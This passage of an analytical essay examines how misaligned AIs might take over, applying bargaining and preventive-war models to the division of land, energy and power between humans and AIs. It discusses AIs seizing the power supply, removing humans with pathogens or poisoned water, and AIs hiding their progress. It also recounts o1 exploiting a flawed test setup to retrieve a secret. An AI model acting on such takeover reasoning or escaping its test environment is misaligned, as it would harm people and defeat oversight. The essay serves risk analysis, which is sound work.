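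The lawyer is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it would more likely be short of chips or energy. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and that is better than humans at every task involved. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it will do the work itself, because feeding and housing people takes energy that it could use more efficiently. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write, it would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

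Comparative advantage guarantees that some wage exists at which both sides would gain from trade, but that wage may be too low to live on. Suppose it takes $20 of energy a day to keep a worker alive, and the worker can look after a row of servers. A robot can do the same job with $5 of energy and some chip time to control it. If the chip time costs $30, the robot costs $35 a day, and the AI gains by hiring a person at any wage between $20 and $35. If the chip time falls to $10, the robot costs $15. The AI would still gain by hiring a person for $14, but the person would starve. Similarly, horses could still pull loads after tractors and lorries arrived, but for most owners the work no longer covered the cost of feed.

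In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra calls this stage *supremacy*, the point at which an industry would produce more if it had no humans in it. Her example is chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a strong computer. By then, human help is no longer worth the effort of organizing it or the food the workers eat. A chip shortage could delay this stage, but an AI short of chips would have strong reason to make more.

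Salib and Goldstein give other reasons why trade might continue. Humans own things that AIs could buy, although this lasts only until the AIs have bought them. AIs trained on human writing might like having humans do certain jobs, though Salib and Goldstein admit this is speculative. They also note that if automation made most goods cheap, the remaining human services could make up a larger share of the economy. That would be good for human incomes, but services that humans sell to each other, such as haircuts, give them no leverage over AIs, because AIs lose nothing if those services stop.

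### How much AIs depended on people in late 2026

AIs' dependence on humans is shrinking fastest in AI research. Cotra calls AIs *adequate* in a field when they could make some progress there without humans. In April 2026 she thought they were probably not yet adequate in AI research, and that teams of AI agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks. She expected them to become adequate within a couple of years.

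In September, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully on its own. These figures rely on ratings by Claude models, so they may be fairly inaccurate, although the rise since February is very large.

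METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

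Judgment is probably the most valuable thing that human researchers could still withhold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. But models are still weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In its wider tests, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

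Human research and white-collar work may not be valuable for long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a leading company would rather have AIs do its research alone than have the best human researchers do it without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and both depend heavily on METR's assessment of a single company.

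Automation of physical work is much further behind. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) cites Anthropic research finding that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US working time. AIs preparing for a conflict might accept expensive robots, but they would first need enough of them. In October 2026 Tesla said it had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoid robots a year. Palihapitiya calculates that at that rate the line would take less than three days to match the number of full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, which implies sales of roughly 8,000 or fewer.

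If robot sales started at 8,000 in 2025 and doubled every year, they would reach about 8 million in 2035, for a total of about 16 million. That is close to the tens of millions of workers in Cotra's guess, if each robot could replace one person and none broke. Lee doubts both conditions. He says that current robot hands are nowhere near as good as human ones, and that a robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't worth buying. He also expects companies to keep automating 95% or 99% of a job and hiring a person for the rest. Those people would be spread across the world, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site.

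Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the robots' brains, which are improving quickly. She also expects companies to train AIs on the unwritten skills of chip workers because it would be profitable. Very capable AIs might not need humanoid robots if they could invent tiny machines that copied themselves. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that stories about AI takeover treat the physical world too much like a computer to be hacked. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilization takes a long time, however clever the planner is.

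In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined a *self-sufficient* AI population as one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to run its own power stations, mines, chip factories and robots. She thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee, on the other side of the debate, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen. Neither has a detailed count of the people AIs now depend on, though Cotra says she would like somebody to make one.

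AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves. But Cotra also thinks AIs could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. They would then have to keep those workers alive and able to work, but would have much less reason to give anything to the billions of people whose work they didn't need.

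## How much land and energy humans need, and what granting it would cost AIs

People whose work AIs didn't need would still need food, energy and somewhere to live. In the bargaining model, humans who are almost certain to lose a fight can get at most as much as the AIs would lose by removing them. That amount doesn't depend on what people need, so a settlement might not feed everyone.

AIs could remove humans by spreading a lethal pathogen, poisoning the water supply or wrecking harvests for a few years, any of which would take far fewer resources than supporting eight billion people indefinitely. Human bargaining power would then depend on what people could destroy or withhold. If the AIs had equipment all over the planet, even every nuclear weapon on Earth might not do enough damage to outweigh the resources they would save by removing humans. Whether humans could bargain for enough to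 live on also depends on how much they need, which we can estimate.

### Land for housing and food

If everyone lived at roughly the density of Bangladesh, the most crowded of the larger countries, the world's 8.3 billion people would take up 6.4 million square kilometres. This estimate uses a rounded density of 1,300 people per square kilometre. Our World in Data gives Bangladesh's density in 2026 as 1,366, against a world average of 64.

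The percentage depends on which land we count. *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), lists 130 million square kilometres, excluding Antarctica. People would need 4.9% of that. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) counts 149 million square kilometres including all the ice, which lowers the share to 4.3%, and 104 million that are habitable, which raises it to 6.1%.

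Farms take up far more land than homes. FAO counts 48 million square kilometres of farmland, or 37% of the 130 million square kilometres it gives for the world's land area. Adding the 6.4 million for housing brings the total to 42%, about two thirds of a hectare per person.

People could manage with much less land. According to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024), livestock take up 80% of farmland, yet meat, dairy and farmed fish provide only 17% of the world's calories. The crops that people eat directly need about 7.7 million square kilometres. If everyone gave up animal products and replaced the calories with more of the same crops, those crops would need about 9.3 million. With housing, that comes to 15.7 million square kilometres, or 12% of the land, about 1,900 square metres per person.

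This estimate is rough. It counts some land twice, because Bangladesh's density already includes its rice fields, and towns and cities today cover only about 1.5 million square kilometres. But it leaves no room for mines, forests or factories, and it assumes a change of diet that would take years.

Even so, 12% is more than humans could get in the running example of a war that the AIs would almost certainly win. If the two sides were dividing Earth's land, the top of the bargaining range, 5.95%, would support about 4.1 billion people. Nash's equal split would support 2.4 billion, and a take-it-or-leave-it offer from the AIs would support about 650 million.

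A deal on those terms might not hold, because it would leave billions of people without food. War would be no worse for them than peace, so they would have good reason to fight even if their chances were poor.

### Energy

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8.3 billion people need about 0.8 terawatts to stay alive (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Vehicles, heating, factories and everything else bring human energy use to roughly 20 terawatts. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, and the Sun's total output is around 380 trillion terawatts.

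| What humans would keep | Terawatts | Share of the sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to run human bodies | 0.8 | 0.0005% | 1 part in 500 trillion |
| Current energy use | 20 | 0.01% | 1 part in 20 trillion |
| Sunlight on 9.3 million square kilometres of crops | about 1,700 | 1% | 1 part in 200 billion |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 100% | 1 part in 2 billion |

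The crops receive about 2,000 times as much energy as the people who eat them use, because plants turn very little sunlight into food. If AIs could make food from electricity at 10% efficiency, they could feed everyone with about 8 terawatts and keep the fields for themselves.

In one forum exchange, Barnett imagined AIs owning 99.99% of the universe and humans 0.01%, with every human vastly richer than today because the universe is so big. He meant this as an illustration, and it is not his central estimate. Whether 0.01% is generous depends entirely on what it is a share of:

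- 0.01% of Earth's land is 1.3 million hectares, or 1.6 square metres per person, which is smaller than a single bed. At 1,900 square metres each, it would house and feed about 7 million people.
- 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth is 17 terawatts, nearly as much energy as people use today, but it leaves nothing for crops.
- 0.01% of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

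Barnett's example therefore works only if humans get a share of what AIs later find in space, because dividing today's resources in the same proportions would kill almost everyone.

### What sparing humans would cost before and after AIs reach space

While AIs are confined to Earth, giving up 12% of the land is a serious concession. People also need a tolerable climate, which limits what AIs can do with the other 88%. If AIs ran nuclear or fusion plants, nearly all the energy would end up as heat. At about 1,200 terawatts, sixty times what people use now, that heat would warm the planet roughly as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. An industry that started at today's energy use and doubled every year would reach that level in six years. The AIs would then have to stop growing on Earth, move their industry into space, or let the planet become unlivable.

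If the AIs can expand into space, the same concession only delays them briefly. Suppose their industry doubles every year and its size is proportional to the land it starts with. If humans keep 12% of the land, the industry reaches any given size about ten weeks later. If they keep 42%, the delay is about nine months. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an informal estimate of how many people would die, guesses that keeping people alive would slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would then lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Such a small fraction is plausible because the expansion of the universe takes billions of years to carry distant galaxies out of reach.

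These figures are for patient AIs. An AI that valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait would lose a tenth of the value it hoped for if it were delayed by a year. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that such an AI might also be more willing to make a deal than to attempt a takeover. Competition could also increase the loss. If several AIs were racing to claim resources, a ten-week delay could leave one that spared humans permanently behind.

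The most humans could bargain for also shrinks when AIs measure their losses this way. If a war would delay the AIs by two years and sparing humans would delay them by ten weeks, they should prefer to spare humans. But if they could kill everyone in a week without damaging anything they wanted, they would save time by doing so.

Even a small chance of defeat could matter more than these delays. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything in a fight with humans would lose, in expectation, a millionth of all it could ever have, which is a thousand times the billionth it might give up by sparing them. But humans left alive could build a rival AI, so a cautious AI would have to decide whether it was riskier to fight them or to leave them alone.

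### Yudkowsky on sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that AIs that don't care about humans would refuse to give up even a tiny share of their resources to spare humanity. He is answering people who expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with a *Dyson shell*, a layer of collectors that captures all its light. Leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods company LVMH, is $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that doesn't mean he will send it to any particular stranger.

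Yudkowsky doesn't expect trade to help much either. He compares it to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might like the Oreo, but he can buy one for far less. To keep their sunlight through trade, humans would have to use it to produce more of what the AIs value than the AIs could produce with it themselves.

Yudkowsky accepts that AIs that wanted to keep people alive would need only 800 gigawatts to power their bodies. But he argues that the
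size of the solar system would not lead AIs to do this if they didn't want to.

On the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence), commenters questioned the $77. One noted that AIs would have the rest of the reachable universe as well as the Sun, so Earth's sunlight would be a far smaller fraction of their wealth. Another pointed out that a hole in the shell wouldn't be enough, because the shell would give off the energy it captured as infrared, and Earth would receive about as much of that as it now receives in sunlight. The infrared and sunlight together would warm the planet by something like 50°C or more unless the AIs directed the heat elsewhere.

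AIs might also want the Sun for its material. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which AIs could use to build computers. To preserve Earth's sunlight, they would have to forgo the Sun's material or at least extract it more slowly. Replacing sunlight with lamps would take fewer resources, but people would then depend on the AIs to keep the lamps on.

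### Slight concern for humans

Arnault has donated about $100 million, according to a commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. That is roughly 0.1% of his wealth, a far larger fraction than Earth's sunlight would be for the AIs. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, and an AI might have billions of causes it liked better than humanity. That is a fair reply to a stranger asking for $77, but humans would be asking to keep something they already had. Another commenter suggested a closer comparison, in which Arnault takes over a small company that earns its founder $77 a year, makes a fortune from it, and is then asked to pay the founder a pension of $77 a year. Many billionaires would probably agree to that.

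Other commenters thought Yudkowsky should have answered Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who thinks that AIs might care about humans slightly. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also relies on this possibility. It estimates a chance of around 70% that AIs which had taken over would have a small motive to keep people alive, and that it would be enough to stop their industry from wiping people out. The motive could be the AIs' own concern, or a reward from someone else who cared, such as an alien civilization. A follow-up comment puts the chance that the AIs' own concern would be enough at only about 35%. The overall estimate is still that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Many of those deaths would come from the takeover itself, when killing people might help the AIs win and slight concern would do little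 to stop them.

AIs that cared slightly about humans might also save them without saving Earth. They could boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or scan human brains and run the copies on computers, which might take as little as a trillionth of the AIs' resources. An AI could also care about humans in a way that humans would hate, for instance by remaking them into something it liked better.

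### Caution about being in a test

An AI that cares nothing for humans might still spare them if it suspects that it is in a simulation and will be rewarded for doing so. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humans build safe AI and settle much of the universe, they should run many realistic simulations of worlds in which an AI takes over. A simulated AI would get ten real planets if it spared its humans and changed its own code so that it would never harm them, but at most a server to run on if it harmed them.

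An AI that has just taken over the real world can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If it values only planets, and values each one equally, sparing Earth is the better choice when the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. With a reward of a thousand planets, the threshold would be about 0.1%.

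Nate Soares, a long-time colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubts that the AI would take the offer seriously. He suspects that whether humans succeed is already mostly settled, so there may be almost no worlds where they survive to give the reward. He thinks the survivors might also prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that many people would gladly give up a few planets to save Earth in another world, and promises to contribute. The AI would also have to consider other possible simulators, who might reward it for something different. The argument gives AIs some reason for restraint, but humans would be relying on how the AIs judged the very strange probability that simulators would reward them for it.

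### Whether more is always worth the same

Much of this disagreement is about how AIs would value additional resources. Suppose sparing humans requires AIs to give up a billionth of everything they can reach, and that this billionth is a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. An AI that values every star equally will spare humans only if it values them more than a hundred billion stars. An AI that valued humans as much as a million stars would be quite fond of them by ordinary standards, but it would still let them die to keep the galaxy.

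If each doubling of the AI's resources is worth the same to it, each additional star matters less the more it already has. Its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, and giving up a fraction *f* lowers that satisfaction by −ln(1 − f). When *f* is a billionth, the loss is also about a billionth, on a scale where doubling its resources is worth 0.69. The AI would spare humans even if it cared about them only a millionth as much as about doubling its resources. If it could never leave Earth and had to give up 12% of the land, the loss would be 0.13, so to spare humans it would need to care about them more than a hundred million times as much as it would if it could expand into space.

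Growing richer therefore makes the second kind of AI more generous, but not the first, which values each hectare as much as ever. Diminishing value would also make an AI more reluctant to risk what it had in a war. In the extreme case, an AI wants something limited, such as its own survival, and has little use for more resources. Matolcsi thinks such an AI could be persuaded to give up much more in return for a promised reward, perhaps even to hand over power to a successor that shared human goals.

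Yudkowsky expects AIs to want more without limit. If more energy always helped with even one of an AI's hundreds of goals, the AI would have a use for all the Sun's light. He also argues that companies train AIs to be relentless because relentless AIs solve harder problems. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a secret, but the program failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret.

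That test showed persistence on a single task, which is weak evidence that an AI would want every star. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* gave an example that points the other way. HexHex, a program trained only to win the board game Hex, often takes longer than necessary to finish once a win is assured, and its developers struggled to make it finish faster. Its training rewarded winning but gave no extra reward for winning quickly.

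Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* debated the same question with an analogy to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. The reply was that some kinds of concern don't work this way. Even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, and learning that the galaxy was bigger wouldn't change their minds. Critics answered that this may be a human quirk that training might not give an AI. Humans are the only known minds that can consider such a choice, so it is hard to say who is right.

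## Why the human share falls as AIs grow stronger

A settlement that gave humans enough to live on might not last, because humans and AIs would still share the planet and either side could demand new terms (a *renegotiation*) when its position improved. Renegotiation usually follows a *power shift*, a change over time in what each side could get by fighting.

### Bargaining again every year

Suppose the disputed resources produce an income that humans and AIs divide each year. Neither side can make a credible promise about later years. In any year, either side can go to war instead, and the winner takes all the income from then on, minus the fraction *d* that the war destroys.

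If both sides expect their odds to stay the same, each year's deal has to fall within the limits worked out earlier. Humans won't accept less than (1 − p)(1 − d), and the AIs won't leave them more than 1 − p(1 − d). Here is what happens to those limits as the AIs become likelier to win and a war becomes less destructive:

| AIs' chance of winning (*p*) | Fraction a war would destroy (*d*) | What the AIs can expect from war | Human share in a settlement |
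|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 80% | 15% | 68% | 17–32% |
| 95% | 5% | 90.25% | 4.75–9.75% |
| 99% | 1% | 98.01% | 0.99–1.99% |

The values of *p* and *d* are only illustrative. The limits differ from those in Goldstein's paper, where the range runs from p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), the two sides' expected payoffs from war. At even odds both payoffs are 40%, which would leave no range.

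None of the ranges overlap. Humans who bargained well at even odds and got 60% would have to give up at least 28 points once the AIs' chance of winning reached 80%, because the AIs could then expect 68% from a war. Even humans who had bargained badly and got only 40% would have to give up at least 8. Bargaining skill helps humans at any given moment, but in this example the change in power matters more.

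The human share falls as AIs become more likely to win a war and as the war they could wage becomes less destructive. If the AIs' odds rose to 99% but a war would still destroy a fifth of everything, humans could get anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, depending on how well they bargained. If the odds stayed even but a war would destroy only 1%, they would get between 49.5% and 50.5%. Humans are certain to end up with almost nothing only when the AIs are nearly sure to win and a war would destroy very little.

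### The same damage in a growing economy

The human share can also fall without humans becoming weaker in absolute terms. Suppose the disputed income is $100 trillion a year, and the AIs are certain to win a war, but the war would permanently reduce that income by $5 trillion a year. The AIs would concede at most $5 trillion a year to avoid the war, or 5% of the total. If the income grows to $1,000 trillion a year and a war would still reduce it by $5 trillion, humans can get at most 0.5%. At $10,000 trillion, they can get at most 0.05%.

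Humans would still have the same $5 trillion a year, or about $600 for each of 8.3 billion people. They would be no poorer if prices stayed the same, but the price of land would probably rise, because its supply is fixed and the AIs would have far more to spend on it. That could raise the price of food, so the same income would buy less and less of it.

Humans do much better if they keep even a small chance of winning. If the AIs' chance of winning is 99%, humans could get up to 1% of the whole economy plus nearly all of the $5 trillion. That is about $6 trillion at first and about $105 trillion when the economy reaches $10,000 trillion. Humans would then have more than the entire original income, though only about 1% of the new one. This is close to the future Barnett says he would be happy with. But if the AIs' chance had meanwhile risen to 99.99%, humans could get at most about $6 trillion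 and would have gained almost nothing from the growth.

Whether the damage stays fixed depends on what humans are threatening. A stock of missiles can destroy only so much, however rich the AIs become, so the leverage it gives falls behind their growth from the start. Leverage that comes from being needed can keep pace for a while. For example, a strike by the people who repair data centres would do more damage as the AIs built more data centres, at least until they had robots to do the repairs.

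### Why a declining side might fight

Humans who expect their share to fall may prefer to fight while their odds are still good. Such a *preventive war* can happen even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and will become.

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) finds the same problem in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. In one, a temporarily weak government wants to appease rebels. A single year's concessions aren't enough, so it has to promise them a share of power for years to come. The rebels expect the government to break the promise once it recovers, so they fight while it is weak. Powell derives a general condition under which bargaining must fail in this way, and it is fairly easy to derive for humans and AIs.

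If humans fight this year, they can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) every year from now on. With a discount factor of δ, this is worth

(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

Now suppose they keep the peace. The best they could possibly do this year is to receive all the income, which is 1. By next year the AIs will be stronger, with odds of p′ in a war that would destroy d′. The AIs could then get p′(1 − d′) a year by fighting, so they will leave humans at most 1 − p′(1 − d′). Peace is therefore worth at most

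1 + δ[1 − p′(1 − d′)] / (1 − δ)

Humans will fight if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δp′(1 − d′) − p(1 − d) > d

On the left is the increase in what the AIs can expect from war, with next year's figure discounted. On the right is *d*, which is what the two sides save by keeping the peace. If both are very patient, δ is close to 1 and the condition becomes

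p′(1 − d′) − p(1 − d) > d

This is the same as saying that the least humans would accept today is more than the most they could get next year. Every step in the example meets the condition:

| Change in the AIs' odds | Increase in what they expect from war | Gain from peace before the change | Humans fight if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 28 points | 20 points | 0.88 |
| 80% to 95% | 22.25 points | 15 points | 0.92 |
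| 95% to 99% | 7.76 points | 5 points | 0.97 |

At even odds, for instance, humans can expect 40% a year from war. If they wait until the AIs' odds are 80%, they can get at most 32%, so they lose at least 8 points every year. The AIs could offer all of this year's income to make up for this. That would be 60 points more than humans could expect from fighting, enough to cover seven and a half years of losses. Humans who cared only about the next few years would accept, but patient ones would refuse.

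Both sides would be better off if the AIs promised humans 45% forever and kept the promise. The AIs might even mean it at the time, but a year later they could get 68% by force. Humans know this in advance, so the offer is worth little to them without some way of binding the AIs to it.

But each step in the example is a very large change for a single year. Powell suggests that differences in economic growth have shifted military power too slowly to cause wars between states in this way, although he says it is hard to know what numbers to put into such a simple model. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarizes an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs, which also finds that economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts in power. Most such shifts come from a decision to invest in weapons. Debs and Monteiro argue that war requires some uncertainty about whether a state is investing,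 because if rivals could see the decision clearly, a state that expected the investment to provoke an attack wouldn't make it.

### Slow decline

If the AIs gained strength slowly, no single year's change would meet Powell's condition. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) shows that slow shifts can also cause war if they go on long enough. The declining side considers all its future losses, and many small ones can add up to more than it would lose by fighting.

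Suppose the AIs' chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 95% over twenty years, passing 80% after ten. The share of income they can expect from war then rises by less than three percentage points a year, while a war would always destroy at least 5% of the income. Humans looking one year ahead therefore never have enough reason to fight.

Looking twenty years ahead, humans may have a reason to fight at once. A generous deal would give them all the income for those twenty years, which is far more than the AIs would really allow, and 9.75% from then on. To humans with a δ of 0.99, this deal is worth the same as a steady 26% a year. Fighting at the start is worth a steady 40%, so they should fight. With these numbers, the same holds for any δ above about 0.98, meaning humans discount the future by less than 2% a year. With a δ of 0.95, the deal would be worth far more than a war, and the calculation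 no longer shows that peace must fail.

Krainin also finds that a power shift may lead to war only after a delay. If the steepest part of the decline is ten years away, the declining side can collect its share in peace until then and fight shortly before its prospects collapse. Several peaceful years between humans and AIs would therefore be weak evidence that their settlement was stable, especially if everyone expected a big change in power later.

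### A laboratory test

These ideas are hard to test on real wars because nobody can measure how much past leaders cared about the future. In 2009 the political scientist Dustin Tingley tested them with students playing for money. His paper *The Dark Side of the Future* describes the game, which is based on a model of Fearon's. Two anonymous players divide a dollar in each round. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, each player pays 20 cents and a computer draws a winner, who gets the whole dollar in that round and every later one.

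The proposer was the rising power, with a 30% chance of winning the draw in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. After each round, the game had a 70% chance of continuing in one version and a 30% chance in the other. This probability serves as δ because it determines how much the later rounds are worth. Thirty-six students played each version.

In the longer game, a declining player could expect to make about $2.13 by rejecting the first offer, but only about $1.56 by accepting it, even if the proposer offered the entire first dollar. A rational player should therefore have rejected every first offer. In the shorter game, the second round usually didn't happen, and an offer of 73 cents should have been enough for the declining player to accept.

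Each student played everyone else in the session once, and then they all played each other again. These are the percentages of first offers that declining players rejected:

| Offers counted | Time through | Longer game | Shorter game |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 54% | 55% |
| All | Second | 63% | 51% |
| 70 cents or more | First | 43% | 24% |
| 70 cents or more | Second | 61% | 35% |

Once players had some experience, they fought more often in the longer game, as the theory predicts. The evidence across all offers is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. It is much stronger for offers of 70 cents or more, which are more informative because players in both versions nearly always rejected offers below half.

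The theory did much worse at predicting how often people would fight. It implied that players would reject every first offer in the longer game and none in the shorter one, but they rejected 63% and 51%. Low offers probably caused some of the fighting in the shorter game, because even the second time through, proposers offered only 63 cents on average. In the longer game, the declining player accepted more than a third of first offers when they should have rejected them.

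Experience seemed to make people play more as the theory predicts. Tingley tested whether teaching had the same effect, using a separate group of students on a game theory course. Those who played after a lecture on repeated games were about nine percentage points more likely to reject first offers than those who played before it. But the sample was small, and the true effect could have been anything from a five-point decrease to a 25-point increase.

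These results support the claim that caring about the future can make a declining side more willing to fight. They don't show whether larger power shifts cause more fighting, because the shift was the same size in every game.

### When humans would accept the decline

The students in Tingley's experiment risked 20 cents by fighting, while a war with AIs could kill billions of people. The calculation of when humans would fight has so far included only lost income, not deaths.

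At even odds, humans can expect 40% of all income from war, or up to 32% if they wait until the AIs' odds of winning reach 80%. They should accept this decline if they consider the deaths in a war worse than losing 8% of all income forever. The loss from waiting falls to 7.25% when the AIs' odds are about to rise from 80% to 95%, and to 2.76% when they are about to rise from 95% to 99%. Most people would probably give up much more than that to avoid a war with AIs.

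The separate costs of war introduced earlier, c_H for humans and c_A for the AIs, give a general version of this. If both sides are patient, humans have to fight only if

p′ − p > c_H + c_A′

where c_A′ is what a war would cost the AIs next year. The increase in the AIs' odds has to be larger than the two costs combined, which is also what Powell finds in his example of preventive war. Since odds can't rise by more than 100 points, humans who would lose more than the whole pot in a war should never start one for this reason.

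But this assumes that humans would get the best terms after the decline. In Powell's example the declining side makes the offers, so it can keep everything the rising side would not fight for. In Tingley's game the rising side makes the offers, and the declining side gets only what it could expect from war. In that case, fear of war does little to keep the peace.

Suppose humans think the deaths in a war would be as bad as losing 15% of all income. Fighting now is worth 40 − 15, or 25%. Once the AIs' odds reach 80%, fighting is worth 17 − 15, or 2%, so AIs that set the terms will offer 2%. Humans would still do better to fight now. Their fear of war makes fighting now less attractive, but it also lets the AIs offer less later, so patient humans gain nothing by waiting. They would accept the decline only if a war now would be worse than getting none of the disputed income, which in this example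 means considering the deaths as bad as losing more than 40% of it.

Economic growth can also make the decline easier to accept. Suppose the economy grows only if the AIs are around to run it. If humans fight now at even odds over an income of $100 trillion a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of it, they can expect $40 trillion a year. If they keep the peace and end up with 1% of a $10,000 trillion economy, they get $100 trillion a year. Patient humans should then choose peace, even though their share is much smaller. But if they would end up with only $5 trillion, equal to the damage they could do, war is the better choice. Whether humans should accept a shrinking share depends partly on whether it shrinks faster than the economy grows.

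Humans who put off deciding whether to fight may wait too long to fight on reasonable terms. As they came to rely on AIs for essential services, a war would do them more harm and they would be less likely to win it. If humans were going to fight at all, they would probably do best to fight early, but that is when the danger would be least obvious and they would find it hardest to agree that a war was necessary.

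### How fast the AIs could gain

Goldstein argues that power shifts would be a serious cause of war between humans and AIs, and gives three reasons to expect them. AI systems improve predictably as companies train them with more data and computing power, a pattern researchers call *scaling laws*. They have sometimes gained abilities suddenly, performing tasks that slightly smaller systems couldn't do at all. And AIs can help build better AIs, which could make each improvement come faster than the last.

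When Goldstein wrote, there was little evidence for that last reason. He cited a collection of examples from 2023 and a theoretical argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By late 2026 the evidence was much better. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research, and METR had found that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before.

Faster progress makes preventive war more likely in the model. If the AIs' chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 95% in ten years, humans have a reason to fight at once even if they discount the future by almost 4% a year, compared with 2% when the rise takes twenty years. Goldstein also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who writes that a fast shift leaves the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival.

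Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability, partly because Fearon has argued that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift. Krainin's result suggests that gradual shifts are less safe than Fearon's argument implies, at least when the declining side is patient and can see far ahead. Sudden jumps are still harder to handle, because humans might have no chance to adjust the terms before the AIs could take what they wanted.

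Goldstein's historical cases include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq had any nuclear weapons. A government could similarly attack a data centre if it thought the centre was about to produce an AI that nobody could control. The AIs might expect this and attack first. A rising side normally does better by waiting, since its odds are improving. But if the AIs were sure that humans were about to strike, and surprise would help whichever side moved first, they would have no reason to wait.

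AI progress looks more like an arms programme than ordinary economic growth, because companies decide how much to spend on training each new system. If Debs and Monteiro are right, it would help if everyone could see those decisions and their results. Outsiders can't see them well now, and AIs training their own successors might have good reason to hide them.

Progress in AI research is also a poor measure of who would win a war. An AI that does most of a laboratory's research still depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. The AIs' chance of winning could stay low for years while their research ability improved rapidly, then rise quickly once they had enough robots to run their own power stations and factories.

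## Concessions that weaken humans in the next round

Besides the strength AIs gain on their own, a settlement can make them stronger. If humans hand over a power station to avoid a war this year, the AIs will have one more power station when they make their next demand. Goldstein compares this with the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel took in the Six Day War of 1967. Whoever held it would have a large advantage in the next war, so neither side could safely trade it for peace.

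In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) found that two rational states bargaining over such objects would usually avoid war, even though each concession invites another. Instead, one state gives way a little at a time, and in some cases it ends up with nothing.

### Demands too small to fight over

In Fearon's model, two states divide territory. Here the AIs are the first state, holding x = 1 − h, and humans are the second. In each period the AIs take as much as they like, and humans either accept this or go to war to reverse it. The AIs' chance of winning depends on what they held in the previous period, because they need time to turn new gains into strength. The winner keeps everything permanently, and humans also lose a one-off amount *c* if there is a war.

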